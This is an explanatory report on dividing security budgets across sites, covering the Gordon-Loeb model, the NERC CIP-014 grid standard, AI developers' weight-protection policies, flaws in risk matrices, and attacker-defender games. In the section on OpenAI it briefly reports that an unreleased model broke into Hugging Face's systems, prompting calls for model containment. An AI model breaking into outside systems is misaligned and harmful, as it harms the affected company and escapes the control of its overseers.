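According to *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), Baryshnikov and Lelarge later proved independently that the limit holds for any breach function that is "log-convex". This means that each extra million removes no larger a share of the remaining vulnerability than the million before it. More hours of network monitoring might well meet this condition, but a perimeter wall probably doesn't, since the last stretch does far more good than the first. A firm should therefore check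 whether its own protection meets the condition before it uses the 37% limit to reject a project.

In lecture slides on the Gordon-Loeb model of security spending, Loeb calls the benefits of that spending impossible to measure precisely, because the firm would have to know what it would have lost without it. Willemson saw no reason to assume that either of Gordon and Loeb's formulas described any real case. The model also treats the threat as fixed, and Gordon and Loeb did not intend it for national assets or catastrophic losses, where a cautious decision-maker would spend more than it recommends.

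### Losses the firm doesn't bear

Even a firm that knew its breach function exactly would count only its own losses. Suppose that the site in the first example could cause ten times as much harm to society as to the firm, so that L is 1,000 million for society and 100 million for the firm. Both want to minimise spending plus expected loss, but they disagree about where to stop (all figures except vulnerability are in millions):

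| Spending | Vulnerability left | Firm's spending plus expected loss | Spending plus society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50.0 | 500.0 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 30.0 | 255.0 |
| 10.8 | 0.16 | 26.6 | 168.9 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 30.0 | 120.0 |
| 45 | 0.05 | 50.0 | 95.0 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 63.8 | 98.5 |

The firm does best by spending 10.8 million, but society does best if the firm spends 45 million. The extra 34.2 million cuts society's expected loss by 108 million but the firm's own by only 10.8 million. The rest of the benefit goes to people who aren't paying for it. At 45 million the firm is exactly as badly off as if it had spent nothing, so it has no financial reason to spend that much. A manager who applied the 37% limit to the firm's own expected loss would spend at most 18.4 million.

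The firm would choose to spend 45 million on its own if it had to compensate everyone who was harmed. But a firm can't pay out more than it has, so it would still spend less than that if the loss were large enough to bankrupt it. This could easily happen with model weights, since most of the harm from a theft might fall on people outside the firm. According to Loeb's slides, one firm's security spending also affects the security of other firms, which is another benefit the spender doesn't receive.

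### The grid standard after Metcalf

Regulators can reduce the gap by requiring firms to prioritize sites by the harm an attack would do to everyone. The United States tried this with electricity substations. In April 2013, someone cut telephone cables near the Metcalf substation outside San Jose, California, and then shot at it with rifles. The gunfire damaged 17 transformers at a cost of more than $15 million. Operators rerouted power and avoided a large blackout, but the attack showed how exposed such sites were.

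The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, then ordered mandatory physical protection. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces reliability standards under FERC's supervision, produced a standard called CIP-014, which FERC approved in November 2014.

Owners first screen their substations by voltage and connections. Any substation that operates at 500 kilovolts or more passes. One that operates at 200 to 499 kilovolts passes if it connects to at least three other substations and scores more than 3,000 points. Each line of 200 to 299 kilovolts counts for 700 points, and each line of 300 to 499 kilovolts counts for 1,300. Three 345-kilovolt lines score 3,900 points, which is enough to pass, but four 230-kilovolt lines score only 2,800.

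The owner then studies whether losing any one of these substations could make the grid unstable, split it apart or start a cascade of failures. If so, the substation is critical. A reviewer with no ties to the owner checks the study. If the reviewer wants to add a substation, the owner must add it or record a technical reason for refusing.

The owner assesses threat and vulnerability at each critical substation only after that. It must also document a security plan and get a third-party review, according to a FERC notice on the standard. Owners repeat the first study at least every 30 months if they have critical substations, and every 60 months if they have none.

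The choice of sites therefore depends on the harm to the whole grid, which is much larger than the owner's repair bill. But the standard doesn't set a minimum level of protection, so an owner that bears little of the harm can still write a modest plan. Many grid owners have a reason to spend generously because they can recover approved security costs through customers' rates, but AI developers have no regulated rates to raise.

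There is little evidence of how well CIP-014 has worked. Attacks on substations became more serious in late 2022. In December, gunfire at two substations in Moore County, North Carolina, left about 45,000 customers without power, some of them for days. Industrial Cyber's *NERC 2023 State of Reliability finds cyber and physical security continues to create reliability challenges* reports that the attacks of those months had no impact on the bulk power system. The standard aims only to prevent failures that spread across the grid, so it didn't fail by that measure, though the measure may be too narrow for people affected by local outages.

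FERC told NERC that same month to study the standard. According to a NERC filing, the study was to cover whether the screening criteria were right, whether the risk assessment was adequate, and whether every substation on the bulk system should have a minimum level of protection. NERC reported in April 2023. It defended the screening criteria and opposed a uniform minimum, but found that owners were carrying out the risk assessment inconsistently. This is serious because a substation that the assessment wrongly clears never gets a security plan. In mid-2024 NERC put a revised version of the standard to a vote, under the title *Project 2023-06 CIP-014 Risk Assessment Refinement* (2024).

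Owners reported almost 1,700 physical security incidents in 2022, 10.5% more than in 2021, according to *NERC files report on effectiveness on CIP-014 physical security standard*. That count includes vandalism and covers the whole power system, so it can't show whether the critical substations became safer. Mock attacks like those at nuclear plants would be a better test, but CIP-014 doesn't require them.

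### What AI developers have promised

No standard like CIP-014 binds AI developers, but many have written rules for themselves. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared 12 developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and listed protecting model weights as one of the common elements. Developers usually promise to strengthen this protection if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, such as helping to make biological weapons.

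**Anthropic**, which develops the Claude models, has weakened its promises twice. In May 2025 it dropped the requirement that ASL-3, its protections for current models, stop sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state. Before then, it had excluded only insiders who were both sophisticated and compromised by a state. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 to a model eight days after the change took effect.

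Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said this was more likely to happen through a trick that bypassed the model's safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. The argument overlooks that one employee who stole the weights could publish them and give everyone access at once. The planned ASL-3 controls that Anthropic (2026) describes do still cover insiders, with an insider threat programme and a rule that more than one person must authorise access to weights.

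The bigger change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy dropped the public commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that RAND's SL4, which they describe as protection against theft by state-level attackers, is now only an industry-wide recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

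Anthropic's reason rests on the gap between private and social loss. If only one developer paid for SL4, it would bear the whole cost, while society would remain exposed to the theft of rivals' models. This argument is good if those models are just as dangerous and less well protected, but poor for a developer with a clear lead, because a thief could not get an equally capable model anywhere else. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) partly reflects this distinction. It commits the company to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead. The policy also promises research into protection against the best-resourced attackers, but sets no date for reaching that level.

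Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more favourably. One of Anthropic's justifications for the change was that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protection or even a pause. Owners of chemical plants have the same incentive, but outsiders can check whether a plant has crossed a threshold by measuring how much chlorine it holds.

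**Google DeepMind**, Google's AI laboratory, added protection against insiders less than a year after Anthropic had narrowed its own. In April 2026 it raised its recommended security for models that could cause severe harm through misuse from RAND's SL2 to "Security Level 2+". *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by a member of the research group GovAI, gives examples of what the "+" adds: insider risk teams, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and tests that imitate well-resourced attackers.

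Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes a large exception to the promise by letting the company accept less than the recommended level of security if it judges its security adequate, for example because it matches what others apply to similar models. If every developer reasoned this way, weak security at one would justify weak security at the rest. By contrast, under Anthropic's policy, the company will make a significant effort to match a competitor's security measure if it is significantly better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost.

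**OpenAI** ties its safeguards to two levels of capability, High and Critical. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The thresholds are therefore based on the loss to society, but OpenAI still decides how much to spend.

In August 2026 OpenAI said it couldn't rule out the Critical level of cyber capability for an upcoming model, Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI had begun to introduce stricter security measures while developing the model. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating, its first. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that a model rated Critical requires stronger safeguards during development as well as before release.

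Another unreleased OpenAI model had by then broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said that the two events had made it more urgent to improve the monitoring, alignment and containment of models in training. Unlike preventing theft, containment means stopping a model from reaching systems outside the site, which guards at the gate can't help with. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its framework. OpenAI's practice became stricter in 2026, but the new framework may not be stricter than the old one.

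### Protection by model

In all three frameworks, a model's capability determines the protection required. The frameworks are closer to graded standards than to ranked lists of sites, and they use capability as a proxy for the consequences of a breach. This is an advantage for securing weights, because if a developer copies a model to a new data centre, the required protection applies there too, without anyone having to score the site.

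The cost of protecting each site gives developers a reason to keep dangerous models in fewer places. Suppose a new model needs extra protection that costs 8 million per site. Protecting copies at five sites would cost 40 million, while protecting them at two would cost 16 million. Keeping fewer copies also lowers the risk of theft, though it raises the risk of a complete outage.

Rules built around weights miss many of the reasons a site may need protection. They don't cover how to defend a cooling plant against drones or whether to move out of a war zone. A research office may hold valuable algorithmic insights but no weights. The frameworks understandably leave out most physical attacks, because they deal with catastrophic harm from models, and a burnt-out data centre is mainly a loss to its owner and customers. Developers may well rank their sites privately for these other dangers.

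Even for theft, a rule based on the AI model alone ignores differences in threat. Suppose two data centres hold the same weights, but an attempt to steal them is ten times as likely at one as at the other. The frameworks call for the same level of security at both. In the Gordon–Loeb model, L includes the chance of an attempt, so ten times the threat has the same effect as ten times the loss. With the breach function used above, the best spend would be 10.8 million at the less threatened site and 45 million at the other.

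## Can a score built from threat and vulnerability be trusted?

An owner who wants to spend more at the more threatened site has to estimate the threat and combine it with vulnerability. In two 2008 papers, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued that the usual ways of combining them can mislead. *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* criticises the formula in its title, using examples from RAMCAP. CISA describes RAMCAP as a seven-step process in which infrastructure owners work through 41 reference scenarios and calculate risk as a product. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* criticises the coloured charts that many organisations use instead of a calculation.

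### Factors that move together

Suppose a site is open to attack on half of all days, and an attacker strikes on half of all days. Multiplying the two gives a 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 chance of a successful attack on a given day, which is correct if the attacker ignores whether the site is open. But the chance is 0.5 if the attacker strikes only on open days, since every attempt succeeds, and 0 if the attacker strikes only on closed days. Attackers who watch a site will tend to choose the open days, so the product will usually be too low.

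Multiplying threat by vulnerability is sound if vulnerability means the chance that an attempt succeeds. Against an attacker who waits for a day when the site is open, that chance is 1, so a threat of 0.5 gives the right score, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The error comes when an inspector measures how often the site is open and calls that vulnerability. This is an easy mistake to make when one team estimates threat and another inspects the buildings.

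Cox also argued that correlation can reverse a ranking. Suppose half the attempts on one site come from amateurs, who succeed one time in ten and do 1 unit of damage. The other half come from professionals, who succeed nine times in ten and do 9 units. Average vulnerability is 0.5 and average damage is 5, so the product is 2.5 per attempt. But the professionals both succeed more often and do more damage, so the true expected loss is 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 9 = 4.1. At a second site, every attempt has a 0.5 chance of doing 6 units of damage, so the expected loss is 3. Multiplying the averages ranks the second site above the first, although the first has the higher risk. Scoring amateurs and professionals as separate scenarios and adding the results avoids this mistake.

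### Colours and grades

A risk matrix is a table with bands of likelihood along one side and severity along the other. The assessor finds the cell for each risk, and the cell's colour gives the priority. The colours often don't reflect an underlying numerical ranking, though Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) notes a widespread belief that they do.

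Suppose likelihood counts as medium above 0.2, and loss counts as medium between 10 and 50 million. Site A has a 0.19 chance of losing 49 million, and site B has a 0.21 chance of losing 11 million. Both losses are medium, but only B's likelihood is medium, so B can get the more urgent colour even though its expected loss is 2.3 million and A's is 9.3 million.

The errors are worse when likelier attacks do less harm, which is a common pattern in security, since petty thieves are more numerous than foreign intelligence services. Take a matrix with only two bands on each side, divided at a likelihood of 0.5 and a loss of 50. A risk that is high on one side is amber, and a risk that is low on both is green:

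| Site | Likelihood | Loss | Colour | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.6 | 10 | Amber | 6 |
| D | 0.4 | 40 | Green | 16 |
| E | 0.1 | 60 | Amber | 6 |

An owner who protected the amber sites first would leave the largest risk until last. A coin toss between D and either of the others would give better results on average. Real standards can produce such reversals too. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats Cox's example from a US military safety standard, which involves environmental damage from leaking fuel.

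Talbot (2018), a consultant, defends matrices because they prompt discussion in a workshop, which he thinks is sometimes more useful than the rating. He may well be right, but useful discussion only justifies holding the workshop and doesn't make the rating more trustworthy.

Multiplying grades has a similar fault. According to Riedman, who writes a newsletter on risk and security, assessors grade threat, vulnerability and consequence from 1 to 5 at schools, stadiums and power plants. A grade of 4 means more than a grade of 2, but not necessarily twice as much. Suppose site J has grades of 5 for threat and 1 for vulnerability, while site K has 2 for both. J scores 5 × 1 = 5 and K scores 2 × 2 = 4, so J ranks first. If the assessor numbers the same five grades from 0 to 4 instead, J scores 4 × 0 = 0 and K scores 1 × 1 = 1, so K ranks first.

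The grades may also represent unequal steps. If each grade stands for three times the likelihood of the one below, a site graded 5 for threat and 1 for vulnerability has the same chance of a successful attack as a site graded 3 for both, but multiplying the grades gives them scores of 5 and 9. Adding the grades would rank sites correctly on that scale. An assessor who wants to multiply should write down the probability that each grade stands for and multiply the probabilities.

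### What the National Research Council found

A National Research Council committee examined six of DHS's methods and models for a 2010 review that Congress requested. It concluded that only the methods for natural disasters were good enough to support decisions, because the validity and reliability of the others were untested. The committee approved of breaking risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence, but it rejected multiplying the three to calculate terrorism risk, because they depend on one another.

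Flood assessment has what the formula needs. Engineers estimate from decades of records how often a river will reach a given height, then calculate whether the levee will hold and what the water would damage. Unlike an attacker, the river doesn't look for the weakest levee. Even so, the National Academies committee noted that mature assessments of this kind are often uncertain by a factor of 3 to 10. In the first example, the risk at site X was only 2.2 times that at site Y, so an error much smaller than that could reverse their order.

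DHS sometimes presented very uncertain figures as if they were exact. In one method, experts scored fences, gates, parking and access control, and DHS averaged the weighted scores into an index for a whole district. In a demonstration with made-up data for part of Chicago, security improvements raised the index from 52.48 to 68.78, and DHS claimed a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". That figure is just the percentage increase in the index, and the committee couldn't tell whether it meant 31% fewer deaths, 31% less expected damage or something else. The committee also noted that if each index value could be wrong by 20%, the first might really be 63 and the second 55, which would reverse the result.

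The committee was kinder to FEMA's security grants, although their formula barely measured risk. FEMA lacked the staff and time to assess each applicant's vulnerability, so it set vulnerability to 1 for all of them. For most grants it weighted threat at 20% and consequence at 80%. Population dominated the consequence figure, so FEMA was more or less distributing money by population. The committee found the programmes reasonably well run given the political constraints, but told FEMA to be open about what it was doing. A simple measure that everyone understands may be safer than an elaborate, untested one. *Estimating Terrorism Risk* (Willis, Morral and colleagues, 2005) had recommended population weighted by density as a better simple indicator.

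The committee also advised against combining terrorism and natural disasters in a single number, because the available methods couldn't put such different risks on a common scale. The State Department's newer method for choosing embassy projects, which considers earthquakes as well as attacks, may have the same problem.

### Protection changes the threat

Some problems would remain even with better data, because attackers respond to protection. Suppose an attacker makes one attempt a year and always picks the easier of two equally valuable sites. An attempt has a 0.6 chance of success at site G and a 0.3 chance at site H. The threat is 1 at G and 0 at H, so G's risk score is 0.6 and H's is 0. The owner spends the whole budget on G and cuts its vulnerability to 0.1.

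With the old threat figures, the owner would expect the yearly chance of a successful attack to fall from 0.6 to 0.1. But the attacker moves to H, so the chance falls only to 0.3. The spending halves the risk, but the score makes it look much more effective than it is and does not show the added risk at H.

The ranking can also influence an attacker who learns of it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a defender who ranks five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who assumes that the defender has prepared for the top two, and that the bottom two are too difficult, chooses the third, so the attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening. Another attacker might attempt whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, which would make almost any ranking come true. Keeping the ranking secret prevents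 both problems, but an attacker can still see a site's walls and guards.

### Ezell's defence and the rejoinder

In *Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk*, Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended probabilistic methods against critics. These critics included a National Research Council committee that had told DHS not to base decisions on its model of biological attacks until it fixed the model's flaws. Ezell and colleagues recognised that terrorists may adapt to defences, and suggested game theory and computer simulation as additional tools, but they considered expected loss a useful first indicator of risk. They argued that all probabilities depend on what the person making the estimate knows, and that terrorism does not differ fundamentally from earthquakes in this respect.

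There is a good practical case for this view. An owner has to decide which site to protect, and without stating a probability will probably act on an unstated one. Writing it down at least lets a colleague challenge it. An analyst who expects attackers to wait for a lapse in security can also include that in the estimate.

Brown and Cox replied that the attacker may know things the analyst doesn't. In their main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if successful. The defender can reduce the deaths from one attack to 100,000 or the deaths from each to 200,000. The usual analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and recommends defending against B alone. If the attacker can't learn any more, this is the better choice, saving an expected 540,000 lives compared with 480,000 for splitting the defence.

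If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A when it won't, defending against B alone still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the defence saves 576,000. The best defence has changed even though the defender's estimates of success are the same.

Brown and Cox are less convincing when they conclude that the defender's risk is lowest if the attacker can test both attacks in advance. In this example, testing lowers the threat, or chance of an attack, from 1 to 0.72, because the attacker stays at home when neither attack would work. But every attack that goes ahead then succeeds, so the risk, or chance of a successful attack, rises from 0.6 without testing to 0.72.

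They also show how past attacks can point to the wrong weakness, using invented figures for two types of attack and two groups of attackers:

| Attackers | Type A successes | Type B successes |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B attacks are about twice as likely to succeed as type A attacks for both groups. Type A looks worse in the bottom row only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it, so a defender who sees only that row will think type A is the greater weakness. If the defender blocks type A and attackers switch to type B, their attacks will be about twice as likely to succeed.

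Ezell responded in a letter that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) replied that analysts can't consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Their logic is right, but toy examples can't show how often real scores lead to bad decisions, which an owner choosing a method also needs to know. The two sides are closer than their tone suggests, since both recommend modelling how attackers make decisions.

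### Do experts give the same site the same score?

The most direct test would be to have two teams score the same sites separately and compare the results. Brown and Cox assert that experts' probabilities don't necessarily agree and that nobody can reproduce them independently, but they cite no such test. There is some indirect evidence, such as NERC's finding that grid owners carried out the same risk assessment inconsistently. The National Academies committee found that DHS's choice of experts for threat assessments depended on who was available. A site's threat score could therefore change from year to year because different people estimated it. The committee asked DHS to record the experts' assumptions and dissenting views, and to check over time whether they had been right.

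Multiplying grades turns small disagreements between assessors into large ones. If three assessors grade a site for threat, vulnerability and consequence, and one gives it 2 for each, another 3 and the third 4, their scores are 8, 27 and 64. The middle assessor is only one grade away from each of the others on every factor.

The experts could agree and still be wrong. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* as evidence that expert forecasts of what nations, combatants and leaders will do are slightly less useful than random guesses. Tetlock studied political events, so his findings are only a rough guide to forecasts of attacks on particular sites.

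High accuracy can also be misleading when attacks are rare. Brown and Cox quote an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting crises, which found that simple models could come close to the system's 80% accuracy target largely by assuming that current conditions would continue. Those models missed every new outbreak of conflict. If attackers strike two of 100 sites in a year, an analyst who predicts no attacks will be right about the other 98.

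### What a score is still good for

Screening can tolerate large errors in the score. If an owner examines in detail every site with an expected loss above 1 million a year, a site scored at 50,000 would stay below that threshold even if the estimate were ten times too low. Dropping a site because its threat is low is riskier, since attackers may turn to it once other sites are better protected. Screening by consequence, or by consequence times vulnerability, is safer because these measures depend less on the attackers' current plans.

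Scoring also helps to find gaps. An assessor who gives a site the worst grade for vulnerability because nobody checks contractors' passes has found a weakness worth fixing. A blank in the threat column may show that nobody has asked the intelligence services about that site. These benefits come from asking the same questions about every site, so they remain even if multiplying the grades at the end is meaningless. But the questions have to be broad enough. The National Academies committee worried that DHS's attention to fences and lighting could distract it from more important weaknesses.

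A third use is to record why officials made a decision, and for this the separate estimates and the scenario are more useful than the total score. Two sites may each have an expected loss of 1 million, one from a 0.1 chance of losing 10 million and the other from a 0.001 chance of losing 1 billion. Paté-Cornell points out that expected value alone is not enough for a risk-averse decision-maker. Such a person might reasonably protect the second site first, and a file containing only the score would not explain why.

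Dividing money in proportion to scores is much harder to defend. Splitting 9 million this way between J and K, the two sites graded for threat and vulnerability, would give J 5 million and K 4 million. If the grades ran from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 5, K would get all 9 million. Even a perfect estimate of expected loss would not be enough to decide the split, because it doesn't include the cost of an upgrade, how much risk the upgrade would remove or where the attacker would go next.

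## How should a fixed budget be divided when the attacker chooses the target?

An attacker who can see which sites are well protected will usually strike one that isn't. Risk scores don't account for this, and neither do calculations of how much a single firm should spend against a fixed threat. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) treat the problem as a game in which the defender first divides the budget among the sites, and the attacker then sees the allocation and picks a target.

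### The levelling rule

In Powell's simplest case, money spent at one site has no effect on any other. If the attacker makes a single attempt, knows how well every site is protected, and values each site exactly as the defender does, they will pick the site with the highest expected loss, which is the chance of success times the loss. Extra protection at any other site then doesn't reduce the defender's expected loss.

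The defender should start with the site with the highest expected loss and spend there until its expected loss falls to that of the second highest. The defender then spends on both, in whatever amounts keep their expected losses equal, until both fall to the level of the third, and so on. When the money runs out, every site that received some has the same expected loss. The remaining sites were already below that level and get nothing.

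Take four invented sites and a budget of 12 units, and suppose that each unit lowers the chance of success at a site by 0.05:

| Site | Loss | Chance of success | Expected loss | After spending all on A | After spending in proportion | After levelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.8 | 80 | 20 | 46.2 | 26.7 |
| B | 60 | 0.5 | 30 | 30 | 22.4 | 26.7 |
| C | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 27 | 23.6 | 26.7 |
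| D | 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| **Worst** | | | **80** | **30** | **46.2** | **26.7** |

One unit removes 5 of expected loss at A, 3 at B, 1.5 at C and 0.5 at D. The first ten units go to A, lowering it from 80 to 30, level with B. The next 1.6 units lower A and B together from 30 to 27, level with C. The last 0.4 units lower A, B and C together to about 26.7. In total, A gets 10.67 units, B gets 1.11, C gets 0.22 and D gets none. If the defender can only buy whole units, buying 11 for A and one for B leaves a worst loss of 27, which is almost as good.

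This division leaves A and C equally attractive to the attacker, even though an attempt now succeeds only about a quarter of the time at A and has a 0.89 chance of success at C, which had the weakest protection at the start. The higher chance of success at C is offset by the smaller loss a successful attack there would cause.

Dividing the money in proportion to expected loss does much worse, because it gives more than five units to B, C and D while the attacker attacks A. Powell argued in a 2006 manuscript, *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run*, that US risk management did not treat terrorists as fully strategic and could therefore misallocate a significant amount of money.

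Political rules can do similar damage. In *Choosing What to Protect*, a summary of the work with Oliveros and Samuelson, Bier (2005) cites a US formula that divided about 40% of state terrorism grants equally among the states. An official in a rural Washington State county complained of receiving equipment that the county wouldn't use and that Seattle needed. If the owner of the four sites had to divide 40% of the budget equally, each site would get 1.2 units. Even if A also got the remaining 7.2 units, its expected loss would be 38.

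Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, found that a defender facing chance events should concentrate money where it has the most effect, while one facing a strategic opponent should spread it to lower the expected loss at the worst sites. If a storm were equally likely to hit any of the four sites, and each unit worked as well against storms as against attacks, the best plan would be to spend everything on A. The average loss would be 20.5, compared with 21.25 after levelling. But if everything were spent on A, an attacker would choose B and cause an expected loss of 30.

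Each extra unit also reduces the worst loss by less once several sites are tied for it. The first ten units each cut the worst loss by 5, but a thirteenth would cut it by only 0.83 because the defender would have to split it among three sites. Site D would get nothing until the budget passed 38 units.

### Protection that covers every site

Powell also considered spending on borders, intelligence or counterterrorism, which can protect all the sites at once. Suppose that one unit spent on intelligence would stop a tenth of attempts before they reached any site. That leaves 11 units for the four sites, enough to bring the expected losses at A and B down to 28.1 each. Intelligence then cuts the worst expected loss to 25.3, compared with 26.7 if all 12 units go to the sites. Moving the unit lowers the worst expected loss as long as intelligence stops more than about 5% of attempts.

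This suits an owner with many similar sites, since levelling achieves little there. If the owner had 100 sites identical to A, dividing 12 units among them would lower the worst loss only from 80 to 79.4. Bier and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion for a defender who can choose how much to spend. As the number of equally attractive sites grows, each one becomes less likely to be attacked but costs the same to protect, so eventually none is worth protecting individually. Bier recommends concentrating on a few targets that are more attractive, or making attacks more costly for the attacker.

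The attacker's costs matter because the attacker may choose not to attack at all. Suppose an attack on any of the four sites is worthwhile only if the expected gain is at least 27. Levelling then prevents an attack, while the proportional split does not. But if the attacker needed a gain of at least 81, no site would be worth attacking even before the defender spent anything. As the attacker's costs rise, protection can therefore become more valuable at first and later become unnecessary.

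The example also holds the attacker's effort fixed. Zhuang and Bier (2007), in *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters*, let the attacker choose how hard to try, and found that more protection could lead to either more effort or less. A petty thief may give up when a laboratory installs better locks, but a foreign intelligence service may start looking for an employee to bribe. If a bribe raised the chance of success at A from 0.27 to 0.5, A's expected loss would be 50 and the sites' expected losses would no longer be equal. The owner would have to estimate how vulnerable each site would be once the attacker had responded to the new protection.

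### When the defender doesn't know what the attacker wants

Attackers don't necessarily value what defenders value. Bier cites landmarks such as the Statue of Liberty, which may attract terrorists out of proportion to the deaths and economic damage an attack would cause. In the model by Bier and colleagues, the attacker can see the protection perfectly, but the defender has only a probability distribution for how much the attacker values each site. If the attacker values two sites at a₁ and a₂, and attacks on them would succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the attacker chooses site 1 when a₁p₁ is larger than a₂p₂.

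When the attacker and defender value sites differently, a site can be too well protected. Suppose the attacker values D at 60, but the defender would lose only 10 if an attack there succeeded. After levelling, the attacker expects to gain 0.5 × 60 = 30 at D and 26.7 at each of the other sites, so the attacker chooses D and the defender expects to lose 5. Lowering an attack's chance of success at D to 0.4 would leave the defender worse off, even if it were free. The attacker's expected gain at D would fall to 24, so the attacker would move to another site, where the defender expects to lose 26.7.

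The defender doesn't need to be certain that the attacker values D so highly. If there is a 30% chance of it, leaving D alone gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 26.7 = 20.2, still well below 26.7. But few owners could justify turning down free protection at a building full of people, and the advice depends on the accuracy of the estimate that losing D would mean a loss of 10. A more practical lesson is that an owner should hesitate before spending money to push attackers away from minor sites. Bier notes that terrorists have switched between types of target and suggests that occasional small attacks could even be a sign of a good defence.

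Leaving some sites undefended isn't always right. According to Hausken, in *Choosing what to protect*, a later model by Nikoofal and Zhuang leaves no target undefended. The model is designed to produce a plan that works tolerably well against a range of possible attackers, so it gives more weight to the chance that the defender has misjudged what the attacker wants. An owner with good intelligence about the likely attackers can leave more sites undefended.

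### The same secrets at two sites

Suppose the owner of the four sites copies A's secrets to B, so that a successful attack on either would cause a loss of 100. B's expected loss rises from 30 to 50, and each unit spent there now removes 5, the same as at A. With the same 12 units, levelling gives nine to A and three to B. This lowers an attack's chance of success to 0.35 at both sites, so the worst expected loss is 35. C no longer gets anything because its expected loss is already lower, at 27.

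If the owner kept the old division, A would still be at 26.7 but B would be at 44.4. The extra protection at A would not make the files safer, because a thief could steal the same files from B, the weaker site.

Getting the worst loss back down to 26.7 would take a budget of about 15.6 units, 30% more than before, and the owner should count the increase as part of the cost of keeping the copy.

### Owners who affect each other

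So far we have assumed that one owner controls every site. When sites have different owners, each owner has a reason to divert attackers to the others' sites. Suppose two firms each own a site worth 100, and an attempt on either site has a 0.5 chance of success. One attacker will strike the easier site, or choose at random if the two are equally easy. Each firm can spend 6 to lower the chance of a successful attempt on its own site to 0.4.

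If neither firm spends, each expects to lose 25. If only one spends, the attacker goes to its neighbour, whose expected loss doubles to 50, while its own falls to zero. So both firms spend. The attacker is then equally likely to choose either site again, and each firm expects to lose 20 on top of the 6 it has spent. That total of 26 is slightly worse than the original 25, and a single owner of both sites would have spent nothing.

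Bier calls this a security race, and it is the main reason she and her colleagues prefer central control of the budget. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* describes a more extreme version, in which a stable outcome doesn't always exist. When one does, the defenders protect all of their targets with certainty, which is generally more than would be best for them as a group.

The opposite problem arises when the owners depend on one another's protection. Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal named it in *Interdependent Security* (2003). An airline that pays to screen its own passengers' bags can still lose an aircraft to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't.

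The same logic applies to two firms that share a secret. Suppose that a leak from either would cost each of them 100. Without protection, each firm has a separate 0.2 chance of a leak, and for 18 it can remove its own chance completely. One firm's spending plus expected loss depends on what its partner does:

| | Partner protects | Partner doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm protects** | 18 | 38 |
| **Firm doesn't** | 20 | 36 |

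Each firm should do whatever the other does. If both protect the secret, each pays 18 and neither wants to stop. If neither protects it, each expects to lose 36, but protecting it alone would raise a firm's expected cost to 38. Both could therefore continue to leave the secret unprotected, even though each would prefer that both protect it.

Firms are harder to persuade to start protecting themselves when they have more partners. Protection saves a firm 16 when it has one careless partner but only 2.7 when it has nine, because the secret will probably leak from somewhere else anyway. Kunreuther and Heal showed that persuading a few firms to protect themselves can sometimes lead the rest to do the same, and they discussed insurance, liability, inspections and regulation as ways to bring this about.

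This example treats leaks as independent accidents. If one attacker instead makes a single attempt and chooses the weaker firm, protecting only one firm doesn't reduce the risk, because the attacker targets the other. Protecting the second firm as well then removes the entire risk. A firm therefore has a strong reason to require minimum security by contract before it gives a partner anything valuable.

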